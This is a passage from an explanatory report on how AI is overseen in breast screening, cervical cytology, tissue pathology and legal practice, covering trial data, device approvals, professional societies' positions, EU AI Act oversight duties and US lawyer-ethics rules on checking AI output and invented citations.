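Neither main result transfers to autonomous triage, the last row. If the software wrongly rates a cancer as normal, radiologists have one chance to catch it in MASAI and two in PRAIM, but none under autonomous triage. The trial closest to that arrangement appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) lists it as Elías-Cabot and colleagues' paired trial of AI triage and decision support. According to Bahl (2026), in *Breast Imaging in Focus*, it examined whether radiologists could skip nearly two thirds of screening mammograms by using AI, without more cancers being missed. Trials of this kind that count interval cancers for several years would be a better basis for a screening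 programme's decision than PRAIM.

### An illustration: 100,000 women

PRAIM's data can be used to estimate how many cancers would be missed if the software reported normal images alone, because the software rated every examination, including those in the control group, where no radiologist saw its rating. It rated 262,055 examinations as normal, and radiologists found cancer in 45 of them. The table applies those rates to 100,000 women.

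| Illustration, per 100,000 women screened | Number |
|---|---|
| Cancers that screening finds when radiologists read every image | about 620 |
| Examinations the AI closes as clearly normal | about 56,700 |
| Examinations that still go to a radiologist | about 43,300 |
| Cancers missed among the closed examinations, at 45 per 262,055 | about 10 |

The true number of cancers is higher than 620 because radiologists also miss some. The ten are the additional cancers missed when no human reads the images.

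The estimate of ten missed cancers may be slightly too low. When neither radiologist could see the AI's rating, they found 23 cancers per 100,000 images rated normal, but when at least one of them was using the AI viewer, they found 13. The "normal" tag may have made radiologists less careful, or the difference may come from their choice of cases. At the rate of 23 per 100,000, the software would miss 13 cancers instead of ten. Another product might do worse. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of past examinations in which AI triage would have cut reading by about 70 per cent and missed 2.7 per cent of the cancers found at screening, or about 17 in this illustration.

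Letting AI report normal images alone would save radiologists time. In PRAIM, they spent an average of 39 seconds on an image tagged normal, so reading 56,700 of these images twice takes about 1,200 hours, or roughly 120 hours for each of the ten cancers. Leaving them to AI would remove 57 per cent of the readings but only about 43 per cent of the reading time, because the remaining images take longer to read.

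Eisemann and colleagues ran a similar simulation and found that if no radiologist read the images tagged normal, detection would still be 16.7 per cent higher than in the control group and recalls would fall by 15 per cent. Almost all of the gain in detection comes from the safety net, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses in PRAIM, or about 78 per 100,000 women. A programme can use the safety net while radiologists go on reading every image. Letting AI report the normal images alone saves time and spares some women an unnecessary recall, but it misses a few cancers. A programme short of radiologists might sensibly accept that exchange, especially if the alternative is to screen fewer women, but it should base its decision on the exchange and not on the 17.6 per cent rise in detection.

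### Why certification leaves the double-reading rule in place

A CE certificate means that a notified body has accepted the evidence that a device is safe and performs as intended, but it does not determine how a health service runs its screening. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* reports that Vara's product is available across Europe "subject to national guidelines and clinical readiness", and Vara does not expect any programme to switch immediately.

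Three sets of rules govern the German programme. A federal ordinance permits the X-rays, a directive defines the screening that public health insurance pays for, and an annex to the national contract between doctors and insurers sets out how the screening must be carried out. The ordinance exists because German law forbids exposing healthy people to radiation for screening unless the government has found that the benefit outweighs the risk. It made that finding for a programme in which two doctors read every image.

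The Federal Joint Committee (G-BA), in which doctors, hospitals and insurers negotiate under an impartial chair, writes the directive. Its three impartial members have signalled that they would treat AI as a serious change. In August 2025 they described image reading as a central element of the screening method and said that any change to it must directly affect the balance of benefit and harm (G-BA, 2025). They were objecting to a much smaller reform, which would let specially trained medical assistants take mammograms under a doctor's remote supervision. A study had found the resulting images "slightly worse", and the members wanted a full assessment instead of the shorter procedure the government had chosen.

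In November 2025, the G-BA (2025) members said they expected the environment ministry, which is responsible for radiation protection, to consider adding automated AI to double reading. If the ministry decided to go ahead, they said, the proposal should go through the full scientific assessment. Vara did not yet have its certificate for autonomous triage, and adding AI to double reading is a smaller step than having no reader at all.

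The rules have not changed since. G-BA's *Beschlussentwurf des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über eine Änderung der Krebsfrüherkennungs-Richtlinie (KFE-RL)* (2026), a draft amendment prepared for a decision on 15 October, would lower the starting age to 45 and change details as small as the type of biopsy needle, but it does not mention AI or alter double reading. Lowering the age would add to radiologists' work, which strengthens Vara's case. No German radiology society appears to have replied publicly to the September certificate.

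For now, Vara's certificate is mainly useful as an argument for changing screening guidelines. Vara points out that the guidelines previously had no autonomous product to consider. In PRAIM, two doctors still read every mammogram, as the rules require, but the software was already influencing how long they looked. The median reading time for an image tagged normal was 16 seconds, about half the time for an untagged image.

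### Can monitoring count as human oversight?

Vara says that ATMON provides the human oversight required by the EU's AI Act for high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices of this class. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The oversight measures should be proportionate to the system's risk and autonomy.

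Article 14 does not explicitly require a doctor to approve each diagnosis. Legislators did write in a check on every case for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. So Vara has a good argument that a human can oversee the system as a whole ("on the loop") without reviewing every mammogram ("in the loop").

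The argument is weaker on who monitors the software, because ATMON, which returns a site to human reading automatically, is itself software. Whether the arrangement meets Article 14 will depend on whether a screening unit's head radiologist can see and understand the warning signals, and has the authority to switch off the triage or reopen a closed examination before ATMON reacts. Vara's *Autonomous AI for European Breast Screening* offers health authorities adjustable thresholds and quarterly reviews of outcomes, which would help, although a quarterly review would do little for a woman whose examination the software closed the day before.

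The EU has postponed the human oversight duties in Article 14 of the AI Act until 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices, so no regulator needs to decide soon whether Vara's ATMON meets them. Vara's press release says the Act "will require" such oversight, while the chief executive's post says it already does. The Next Web noticed the difference and concluded that the company is "early rather than compliant". The notified body assessed Vara under medical device law, so its certificate does not show that ATMON satisfies Article 14.

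### Conditions or a veto

Radiologists' organisations outside Germany have taken clearer positions on autonomy. The most detailed is *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by societies from the United States, Canada, Europe, and Australia and New Zealand. It is more open to autonomy than the 2020 American letter that asked regulators to wait. The societies wanted regulators to distinguish clearly between advisory, semi-automated and automated systems, and to require more evidence and a longer record in real use as autonomy increases.

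For software that works alone, they asked for continuous testing, a thorough study of how it fails, staff trained to recognise those failures and a quick way to turn it off. They also noted that when a system is monitored by its results, its mistakes may go unnoticed until enough of them have accumulated. For earlier warning, they suggested that a hospital check whether new images resemble those the software learned from, or run a second AI and compare the answers.

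ATMON meets part of this list because it monitors continuously and has a way back to human reading. Vara has tracked its clinical cases since 2019, which gives it a longer record than most companies, but radiologists also read those images. The societies anticipated this use too. They wrote that even declaring an image normal can have dramatic consequences for a patient, and they suspected that such decisions would need human co-supervision "for some time".

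Later that year, the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists (RANZCR), one of the five signatories, went further. Its *Autonomous AI Position Paper* (2024) calls for a human in the loop. Explaining the policy to members, RANZCR (2024) wrote that even a small mistake can have serious consequences in cancer care, and that humans must stay involved in decisions "no matter how advanced the AI". The college's president, John Slavotinek, co-wrote the joint statement. In AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight*, he says AI can free up specialists and end backlogs, and asks members to supervise it closely.

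In a submission to Australia's device regulator, RANZCR worded its position more carefully, calling human-in-the-loop use the only safe pathway "in the current landscape". Under that wording, a company could use a good trial to argue that the landscape has changed. No trial could satisfy the stricter version, which applies however good the software becomes. Even if the software missed fewer cancers than two radiologists do, a human would still have to read every image, and patients would wait longer as a result.

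Britain's Royal College of Radiologists also wants to keep a person in charge of the report. In a draft, it says that radiologists will continue to issue reports after AI arrives because they take account of symptoms, earlier images and blood tests. This reason is strong in a hospital, where the patient is ill and the image is one piece of evidence among many, but weaker in screening, where the women have no symptoms and the first decision is whether anything on the mammogram needs a closer look. Pathologists faced a similar task with cervical smears, and laboratories were letting machines clear some normal slides long before Vara's certificate.

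## Pathology: machines that screen Pap smears and AI that reads tissue

In 1998 the FDA approved a machine that could report some cervical smears as normal without anyone looking at them, a step it has not publicly taken for any radiology image. But a pathologist still makes every diagnosis from tissue samples such as biopsies, and the main American pathologists' organisation tells Congress that software cannot make a diagnosis.

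### Who reads a Pap smear

A Pap smear is a sample of cells from the cervix. A laboratory stains the cells on a glass slide, and a cytotechnologist, a laboratory specialist who is not a doctor, examines them under a microscope for changes that could lead to cancer. Abnormal slides go to a pathologist, and the cytotechnologist can report the others as negative. CAP Today, the magazine of the College of American Pathologists (CAP), has pointed out that most Pap smears never reach a pathologist. Pathologists had therefore handed normal slides to cytotechnologists before any machine could read them, and automation threatened the cytotechnologists' work more than the pathologists'.

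The work is tiring, and some laboratories rushed it. A pathologist told Paxton, in the same magazine, that a few commercial laboratories had priced smears at almost nothing to win doctors' other business, and had driven cytotechnologists to look at "way too many slides". Concern about such laboratories helped lead to the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), the federal law on laboratory testing. Under CLIA's rules, a cytotechnologist may screen at most 100 conventional slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, and the laboratory must re-examine at least 10 per cent of its negative slides. Laboratories with more smears than their staff could legally read had to hire more people or find a machine.

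### From checking people to replacing them

The first machines rechecked slides that a cytotechnologist had already called negative. The FDA approved NeoPath's AutoPap 300 QC for this purpose in September 1995 and a rival, PAPNET, in November. In Vivo (1996), a trade magazine, reported that the technology had caused controversy among cytopathologists, although none of it replaced manual screening.

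| Machine | What it does | What a person examines |
|---|---|---|
| PAPNET (1995) | Finds suspicious cells on slides already called negative | Images of those cells |
| AutoPap 300 QC (1995) | Picks negative slides for a second look | The slides it picks |
| AutoPap Primary Screening System, later FocalPoint (1998) | Ranks slides by risk and closes those with the lowest scores | The remaining slides, some of them twice |
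| ThinPrep Imaging System (2003) | Moves the microscope to the most suspicious areas | Those areas, and the whole slide if necessary |

Laboratories using PAPNET had to send their slides to a central scanning site, which returned images on tape or CD-ROM. *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* (Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart, 2009) attributes PAPNET's departure from the American market to these logistics and to the high cost of each abnormal case it found.

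In September 1996 an FDA advisory panel turned down NeoPath's request for a larger role for AutoPap, and the company came back with data from about 31,500 slides, according to Citeline's *In Brief*. In January 1998 the panel voted 8–0 for approval with conditions, The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening* reported. Oncology News International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* described a study at five laboratories in which AutoPap missed less disease and raised fewer false alarms than current practice.

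The FDA approved the new use on 5 May 1998. A copy of the approval record, *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, gives the main terms, and Pantanowitz and colleagues explain the scoring.

1. The machine scans each slide and scores it between 0 and 1 for the likelihood of a significant abnormality.
2. Up to 25 per cent of successfully scanned slides, those with the lowest scores, need "no further review". The laboratory can report them as negative and file them.
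3. Cytotechnologists read all the others.
4. The machine selects at least 15 per cent of all slides for a second manual review.
5. The laboratory must not use the machine on slides it has designated "high risk".

This was autonomous triage, 24 years before ChestLink received its CE mark. NeoPath had passed much the same test of equal performance that American radiologists would propose in 2020. It also had an easier case to make, because the machine did one narrow task and the people it replaced were not physicians. Missed cases were also less dangerous, since cervical precancer usually takes years to become cancer and a later smear can often catch what an earlier one missed.

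### Why most laboratories kept a human reader

Nobody appears to have published a count of the laboratories that filed slides unread. The nearest figure comes from *Trends in Cervical Cytology Screening and Reporting Practices* (Crothers, Darragh and colleagues, 2016), a survey of laboratories about their work in 2010. Only 188 of 582, or 32 per cent, used any image-assisted screening device. The share that filed slides unread must have been smaller, because this figure includes users of the ThinPrep imager, which has no such option. FocalPoint did win some large customers, including the health system Kaiser, which chose it after a lengthy study (*How Pap test automation is playing out*, CAP Today, 2006).

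Cost explains much of the reluctance. Suppose a laboratory receives 1,000 smears, of which 950 are negative. Without AutoPap, its staff read 1,000 slides and re-read 95. With AutoPap, they read 750 and re-read 150, which saves 195 readings. At 8.9 slides an hour, the average in the 2010 survey, that is about 22 hours of work. CancerNetwork's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy* put the extra cost of AutoPap at about $8 a slide, or $8,000 for the batch. A laboratory that had to absorb this cost would pay more than $360 for each hour it saved.

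The makers therefore had to sell their machines on accuracy, and laboratories were hard to persuade. According to In Vivo's *The Twisted Tale of Automated Pap Smear Screening*, most users thought the test's error rate was already fairly low. Fear of lawsuits may have helped sales, but it gave laboratories no reason to remove the cytotechnologist. Relias Media's *Automated Pap screening might lower liability risk* presented the systems mostly as a backup to the first reading.

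The ThinPrep imager also saved a comparable amount of work, while a person still looked at part of every slide. Its purpose in the FDA labelling is "to assist in primary cervical cancer screening". According to Crothers and colleagues, the FDA told laboratories in 2010 how to count these slides towards the daily limit. A slide counts as half if the cytotechnologist views only the selected areas, and as one and a half if the whole slide then needs checking. If a quarter of slides need the full check, which was the median in the survey, a cytotechnologist can screen 133 slides a day instead of 100. On the figures above, AutoPap would let the same staff handle about a fifth more smears.

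Some cytology professionals worried more about faster screening than about losing the human reader. Gill (2012) complained to a federal advisory committee that laboratories measured screening time in different ways, often to patients' disadvantage.

### The British trial

*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), a large trial in Greater Manchester, tested both assisted reading and filing slides unread. It collected samples from 73,266 women between 2006 and 2009 and included 72,837 of the women. The trial randomly assigned about a third of the samples to manual reading only. The rest were read both manually and with automated assistance, on either the ThinPrep or the FocalPoint system, and the worse result decided the woman's care. The main measure was how often each method found CIN2+, which means cancer or precancer serious enough to treat.

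Assisted reading found 8 per cent less CIN2+ than manual reading. Staff could read 60 to 80 per cent more slides a day with it, but once the equipment was included, each case found cost almost the same, at £2,892 with automation and £2,838 without. Kitchener and colleagues recommended against adopting assisted reading. Staff also found it more monotonous.

In most of the missed cases, the machine had shown the abnormal cells to a member of staff, who failed to recognise them.

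Several earlier studies in the 2009 review by Pantanowitz and colleagues found that computer-assisted screening improved sensitivity, and some found that cytotechnologists liked it. MAVARIC deserves more weight on accuracy because staff read the same slides manually and with computer assistance, and did not know during the manual reading which slides would also have an assisted reading.

The autonomous part of FocalPoint did better. It marked 22 per cent of slides as needing no further review, and these slides accounted for 3.1 per cent of the CIN2+ that the trial detected. At the trial's rate of disease, that would be about 45 women in every 100,000 screened. Kitchener and colleagues noted in the full report that the function would have missed less than 1 per cent if laboratories had used it only on routine screening samples. The results for the autonomous function and assisted reading are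 not directly comparable, because the machine handled only the easiest slides and people had to read the hard ones. But Kitchener and colleagues thought that filing slides unread, not assisted reading, was worth further consideration, perhaps with a quick manual check for quality control.

### HPV testing removes the easy slides

Laboratory analysers that test for human papillomavirus (HPV) then took over most of this work. HPV causes nearly all cervical cancer, and the analysers can detect it without anyone examining the cells. *HPV testing compared with routine cytology in cervical screening* (Gilham, Sargent and colleagues, 2018) reports that Britain's National Screening Committee recommended HPV testing as the first test largely because of a trial called ARTISTIC. All four British programmes now test for HPV first and use cytology mainly for women who test positive, according to *Digital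 cytology in cervical screening* (2026), a position paper from the Institute of Biomedical Science, which represents laboratory scientists.

The change also weakened the case for filing slides unread. FocalPoint had performed best on routine samples, most of which came from healthy women. The slides laboratories still receive come from women with the virus, and a larger share of them show disease.

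British laboratories now want AI to help with these harder slides. A 2024 survey found 60 vacancies among 426 cytology-related posts. The IBMS cites a model in which Genius, an AI-assisted system from Hologic, cuts average review and reporting time from 12.9 minutes a slide to 4.0. The model assumes Genius is as accurate as manual reading, and MAVARIC is a good reason to test that assumption before relying on it. Scotland has approved digital cytology in principle, provided a validation study shows it performs no worse.

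Newer software may well do better than the machines in MAVARIC. ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance vs Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026) describes a Chinese trial in which AI raised readers' sensitivity from 71.3 to 85.7 per cent. But the four readers were not experts, so they had more room to improve.

The IBMS supports controlled introduction if the work stays "human-led and professionally accountable". It also says laboratories should spend the time saved on complex cases, training and quality, and not treat it as an automatic reason to cut posts. This advice protects jobs, but it is also sensible planning for a service that cannot fill its vacancies.

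In the Association for Pathology Informatics' *Continuation of Remote Digital Cytology Review under CLIA Enforcement Discretion* (2025), eight organisations asked the US agency that enforces CLIA to keep letting staff review digital cytology slides away from the laboratory.

### "Predictions" and "diagnoses"

Pathologists have kept the diagnosis of tissue for themselves. When a surgeon removes a piece of a breast or prostate, a pathologist examines thin stained slices of it and decides whether it contains cancer and, if so, what kind. AI can examine the same slices once a laboratory has scanned them, but only about a quarter of American practices use digital slides, according to CAP's surveys.

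The College of American Pathologists (CAP) told a House health subcommittee in September 2025, "AI tools make predictions. Pathologists make diagnoses" (*Statement for the Record*, 2025). Its *Statement for the Record* (2026), submitted to a subcommittee on employment in February, repeats those sentences and most of the supporting text. CAP argues that a diagnosis combines findings from the tissue with other test results and the patient's history, and that this requires a licensed physician. It adds that companies design their software to flag anything that might matter, so a laboratory that accepted every flag would diagnose disease in healthy people.

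In both statements CAP asked Congress to avoid duplicating existing regulations or interfering with the practice of medicine, and called for investment in digital equipment and training. It wants the pathologists who oversee laboratories to lead in choosing, installing and monitoring AI. In its 2025 statement CAP also supported FDA review, because clear labelling helps pathologists learn how a company trained and tested its product. It also complained there about Medicare cuts and asked that payment for AI recognise the pathologist's "professional role".

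The case for local control is strong because software can perform differently on different laboratories' slides, and each laboratory's pathologists are well placed to notice. The requests about payment show that CAP is also defending its members' income.

The formula fits tissue better than smears. CAP listed Pap smear screening among the established uses of AI and told Congress that in such uses the tools are not meant to make decisions on their own. But the FDA approved AutoPap to make decisions on its own for up to a quarter of slides. The agency's record shows that PAPNET's approval ended in 2009 but shows no withdrawal for AutoPap. CAP could reply that laboratories have long treated a negative smear as a screening result and not a diagnosis, but then the formula would cover only the work that pathologists had not already delegated.

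### Matching the evidence to the risk

The Digital Pathology Association, whose working group included people from universities and industry, published more detailed advice in 2026. Its *Recommendation Statement for the Validation, Implementation, and Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Silberman, Parwani and colleagues, 2026) says that tools with higher clinical risk should have more evidence behind them. An assistive tool, which marks features for a pathologist to examine, needs different evidence from an autonomous one, which produces a diagnostic conclusion itself.

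The right comparison also depends on whether a pathologist can check the answer by eye.

| What the AI does | Example | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Marks something a pathologist can see | An area of possible cancer | Usually the judgement of at least three pathologists |
| Predicts something a pathologist cannot see | Whether a tumour will respond to a drug | What happened to the patients, or another suitable measure |
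| Stands in for another test | A genetic change inferred from an ordinary stained slide | The result of that other test |

Much of the advice concerns scanners. A program trained on one manufacturer's images may perform badly on another's because colour, focus and compression differ. Silberman and colleagues cite a study in which one program analysed the same slides from three scanners. Its score for finding dividing cells, which combines missed cells and false detections, differed by 20 to 40 per cent. They therefore want laboratories to validate the scanner first and then the AI on each scanner model, though laboratories need not repeat the full validation if a study shows that two scanners give matching results. *Is Your Pathology AI Really Ready?* (Allerton, 2026) says that many hospitals use AI without confirming that anyone has validated it for their scanner.

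The association insists that a qualified pathologist oversee all clinical AI, including tools whose output does not need a pathologist's interpretation. A pathologist can oversee such a tool by controlling how the laboratory runs it, without examining every patient's slide. The recommendations therefore leave more room for system-level monitoring than CAP's formula does. However, Silberman and colleagues know of no widely deployed AI that makes independent diagnostic decisions in pathology.

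### What Paige Prostate may do

The FDA authorised Paige Prostate in 2021 only to help pathologists detect suspicious areas on scanned needle biopsies of the prostate. As with Vara's safety net, the pathologist reviews the image first. The software then marks the single most suspicious spot if it finds tissue that looks like cancer. The pathologist must still evaluate the whole slide and may not use the output as the primary diagnosis. The original authorisation covered images from only one scanner, made by Philips.

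Used this way, the software can catch a cancer that the pathologist overlooked but cannot close a benign case. Silberman and colleagues report a study in which the software raised general pathologists' sensitivity from 88.7 to 96.6 per cent without a significant rise in false alarms. Reading first also protects the pathologist's judgement from the software's influence, but it saves little time.

Laboratories have an incentive to reverse the order. Silberman and colleagues describe the product as a triage tool that could let pathologists spend up to 65 per cent less time on negative cases. They also warn that users may come to trust a "second read" program as the primary reader. A pathologist who only glances at a slide because the software found nothing is close to using it that way, even though a doctor signs the report.

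### How laboratories enforce the line

A laboratory's director decides which tools it uses. CLIA requires every clinical laboratory to hold a certificate and to have a director who is responsible for its results. Before reporting patients' results from a new test, the laboratory must show that the test works properly there. Many laboratories also seek accreditation from CAP, whose checklists require evidence of validation. A pathologist who ignored these duties could put the laboratory's certificate or accreditation at risk.

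CAP lobbies for pathologists and also inspects the laboratories where they work. It therefore has more power than the American College of Radiology, which will not pilot its AI accreditation until 2027. CAP's AI committee is preparing a guide to using AI. Albert (2025) reports in *Working out AI validation and implementation* that laboratories should test even FDA-authorised products themselves and watch for bias and changes in their patients.

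Local validation became more important in 2025, when a federal court in Texas struck down the FDA's attempt to regulate tests that laboratories develop for their own use. Silberman and colleagues say that laboratories already run many AI tools as tests of this kind. The laboratory director's validation may be the main check on such a tool before it reaches patients.

Laboratories have also long released results that no doctor examines individually. An analyser measures the salts and sugar in a patient's blood, and staff check the machine with control samples of known value. If a control gives the wrong value, they stop and investigate before releasing results. Medicare pays for such work as a laboratory test rather than a physician's service. Silberman and colleagues explain that AI can fall into the same category if it produces a result without a physician's work, and recommend checking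 it with similar control samples.

This allows AI to be used in tissue pathology without anyone having to call its output a diagnosis. ArteraAI Prostate, for example, combines biopsy images with details such as the patient's age to estimate how dangerous a cancer is and which treatment may help. Medicare's price for it is $706.26, compared with $3,873 for comparable genetic tests.

### Is a diagnosis more than a signed prediction?

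One objection to CAP's distinction is that it describes a difference in status more than in function. A pathologist infers what disease is present from shapes and colours. Pathologists often disagree about borderline cases, which is why Silberman and colleagues want at least three of them when a company tests its software. A program that grades a prostate biopsy draws the same kind of inference from the same slide. If the pathologist agrees and signs, the grade becomes a diagnosis, but the signature changes only who is responsible for it and who gets paid. The objection is stronger for a risk score that no pathologist can verify by eye.

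CAP would reply that interpreting the slide is only part of the job. A pathologist may recognise a rare disease that the software was not trained to detect, or notice that the tissue does not match the surgeon's account and suspect that samples were mixed up. The pathologist can then order another stain or call the surgeon. The pathologist's professional status also has a practical use, because patients and their doctors need to know who is responsible for a result that may lead to surgery.

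The reply is convincing for difficult cases. For routine ones, its strength depends on how often a pathologist's review improves the software's answer, which laboratories could measure. CAP's statements include neither such figures nor a level of performance at which software might report even a plainly benign biopsy alone. NeoPath had to show in 1998 that its machine did at least as well as the practice of the time, and a company with software for benign biopsies could attempt the same comparison.

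## Law: what lawyers must check when they use AI

American lawyers may use AI for almost any task, but they remain responsible for the result. The FDA tests software that reads X-rays before it is sold, but no agency does this for legal software, so lawyers decide for themselves which tools to trust and how closely to check them. Since 2024, bar associations, courts and California's legislature have tried to specify how much checking lawyers must do.

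### Opinion 512, duty by duty

In July 2024 the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, its first on generative AI (software that produces text or other content on request). The committee explained how six duties in the Model Rules already apply to lawyers who use such software, and proposed no new rules.

- *Competence*: Lawyers need not be experts in AI, but they must reasonably understand what a particular tool can and cannot do, and must check its output.
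- *Confidentiality*: Some tools learn from what users type and could reveal it to others. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering case information into such a tool, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough.
- *Communication*: Lawyers must tell clients about AI if they ask, or if its output will influence a significant decision, as when a lawyer uses it to predict the outcome of a trial.
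- *Candour*: Before filing a document, a lawyer must check its citations and analysis and correct any errors, including a failure to mention a binding decision.
- *Supervision*: Managers must set clear policies on AI, and supervisors must train lawyers and staff to follow them.
- *Fees*: A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for time actually spent.

The committee also set an outer limit. Lawyers may not leave it to AI alone to advise clients or negotiate their claims.

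The duty on fees works against lawyers' financial interests. Suppose a lawyer who charges $400 an hour used to spend five hours on a motion and bill $2,000. If the lawyer now spends 15 minutes instructing the software and 75 minutes checking the draft, the bill falls to $600. But $500 of that pays for checking, so a strict duty to check preserves some paid work.

### How much checking is enough?

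Under Opinion 512, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. The opinion gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of long contracts. The lawyer can first test the tool on a smaller set by reading those contracts and comparing them with the summaries. If the summaries are accurate, the lawyer may not have to read the other contracts. Lawyers may also need to check less when they use a tool built for legal work, or when they only want ideas.

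The committee did not say how many contracts make a fair test or how many errors a lawyer may tolerate. Suppose there are 1,000 contracts and each takes 20 minutes to read. Reading 50 of them, chosen at random, would take a lawyer about 17 hours instead of 333. If the lawyer found no faulty summaries among the 50, as many as 56 of the 1,000 could still be faulty, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Reading 300 contracts and finding no faulty summaries would reduce that figure to eight, but would take 100 hours. Fifty-six errors may be acceptable in a general survey of a company's leases, but even one may be too many if a buyer needs to find every contract that a customer could cancel after a takeover.

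Lawyers can fairly complain that such a rule is too vague to follow. Morris (2026), a Los Angeles lawyer, mentions two competing formulas among practitioners in *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC's June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals*, "verify every word" and "review only the final output". Morris thinks neither suits every case, and that is the best defence of a flexible rule. A lawyer should not have to check a letter's formatting as carefully as a brief. But lawyers may learn whether they checked enough only when a judge rules on a mistake. Pathology laboratories can follow an accreditor's checklist, but no comparable body inspects a law firm's AI.

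### From advice to binding rules

Colorado was the first state to put AI into its ethics rules. Its Supreme Court approved three changes on 8 January 2026. Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026), whose three authors all sit on the committee that drafted the changes, calls them "both modest and neutral". A new paragraph warns lawyers that they may be accountable for violations that result from their use of technology. Two comments list ten rules that AI can affect, tell lawyers to keep up with the benefits and risks of technology, and remind them to exercise independent judgement. None of the changes explains how to check an output.

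The American Bar Association (ABA) has been slower to change its Model Rules. Its *2026 Midyear Meeting Daily Journal* (2026) records a new rule on clients who have difficulty making decisions. The Colorado Supreme Court's *Agenda* (2026) for a July meeting of its ethics committee reproduces the ABA's next proposals, none of which concerns AI. They cover subjects such as fees, online reviews and lawyers' own errors. Most would move the substance of ethics opinions dating from 2009 to 2022 into the official comments. If Opinion 512 takes as long, its substance will reach the comments between 2028 and 2041.

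California has gone further. In a letter of 22 August, the California Supreme Court (2025) directed the State Bar, which regulates the state's lawyers, to consider moving the bar's 2023 guidance on AI into the comments on the ethics rules. It also asked the bar to consider AI agents, which are programs that can plan and carry out tasks with little or no human intervention.

In March 2026 the State Bar of California's ethics committee proposed new comments on six rules. The first draft on competence, quoted in Dent's *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice* (2026), required a lawyer to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used for a client. The committee dropped this wording in June, after public comment. Under the new version, published in the State Bar's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct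 Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lawyers must exercise professional judgement over "all aspects" of their use of AI, including what they enter, and verify any legal authority they cite to a court, a client or another party. Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) describes the competence requirement as broader. It covers more of a lawyer's use of AI but no longer expressly requires the lawyer to verify every output.

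The second comment period closed on 6 August, and as of early December there was no public sign of a decision. Mohebbi and Brewer (2026) told the bar's trustees in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* that any rule changes would need the Supreme Court's approval. Even if the court approved them, the State Bar could not discipline a lawyer solely for disregarding a comment, because under California's rules, comments are only guides to interpretation.

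California's legislature acted first, passing SB 574, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. It should take effect on 1 January 2027 under the state's usual timetable. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) had described "a steady stream of cases" in which lawyers and judges relied carelessly on AI. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), forbids lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI. They must take "reasonable steps" to verify its output and tell the court when they have used it in a document they submit. A responsible lawyer must have "personally verified" every citation in a court filing.

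Lawmakers softened this last duty. An earlier version, shown in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), required a lawyer to have "personally read and verified" every citation. The final law drops "read" and does not define verification. A lawyer can confirm in a minute that a case exists, but has to read it to know whether it supports the argument. The law also lets a lawyer avoid sanctions under the section on court filings by withdrawing or correcting the document within 21 days of a formal challenge. This encourages lawyers to admit mistakes, but weakens the incentive to check before filing.

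The Alabama State Bar's formal ethics opinion, *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), holds that AI creates no new duties for lawyers and only "recontextualizes" existing ones. According to the National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026), under the opinion lawyers should verify all AI-generated legal analysis and citations, and they breach the duty of competence if they deploy a tool without "basic due diligence".

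| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What the lawyer must check |
|---|---|---|
| ABA Opinion 512 | Advice | Depends on the tool and the task |
| Colorado's amendments | In force | Not specified |
| Alabama's opinion | Advice | All AI-generated legal analysis and citations |
| California's updated guidance | Advice | All outputs |
| California's draft comments | No decision announced | "All aspects" of use, and every cited authority |
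| California's SB 574 | Signed, not yet in effect | Outputs, by "reasonable steps"; every citation, personally |

A careful lawyer would check much the same things in Alabama as in California. The main practical difference is that California's new law requires lawyers to tell the court about their use of AI. Courts have punished lawyers for invented citations since 2023 under rules that do not mention AI, which gives Alabama's position some support. But lawyers have kept submitting invented citations despite those punishments, and this is the best argument for a more specific law.

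### Invented citations in court

Generative AI can produce a convincing reference to a case that does not exist. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps the database usually cited for the number of court cases involving such errors. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or implied, that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held more than 500 cases worldwide in November 2025 and has grown since.

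The database counts decisions, so one entry can cover many false citations. Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that in August 2026 a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, which would probably make one entry. The database includes people who represent themselves as well as lawyers. It misses false citations that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer withdrew before a judge wrote about them. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, so the count cannot show how often their checks fail.

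The order in *Lacey v. State Farm*, a federal case in California, shows how a false citation can get past several lawyers. In 2025 two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented the same client in an insurance dispute.

1. A lawyer at Ellis George used several AI tools to prepare an outline for a brief.
2. He sent it to colleagues at K&L Gates, who put its contents into the brief. They did not know he had used AI, and did not ask.
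3. Nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing. About nine of the 27 were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist.
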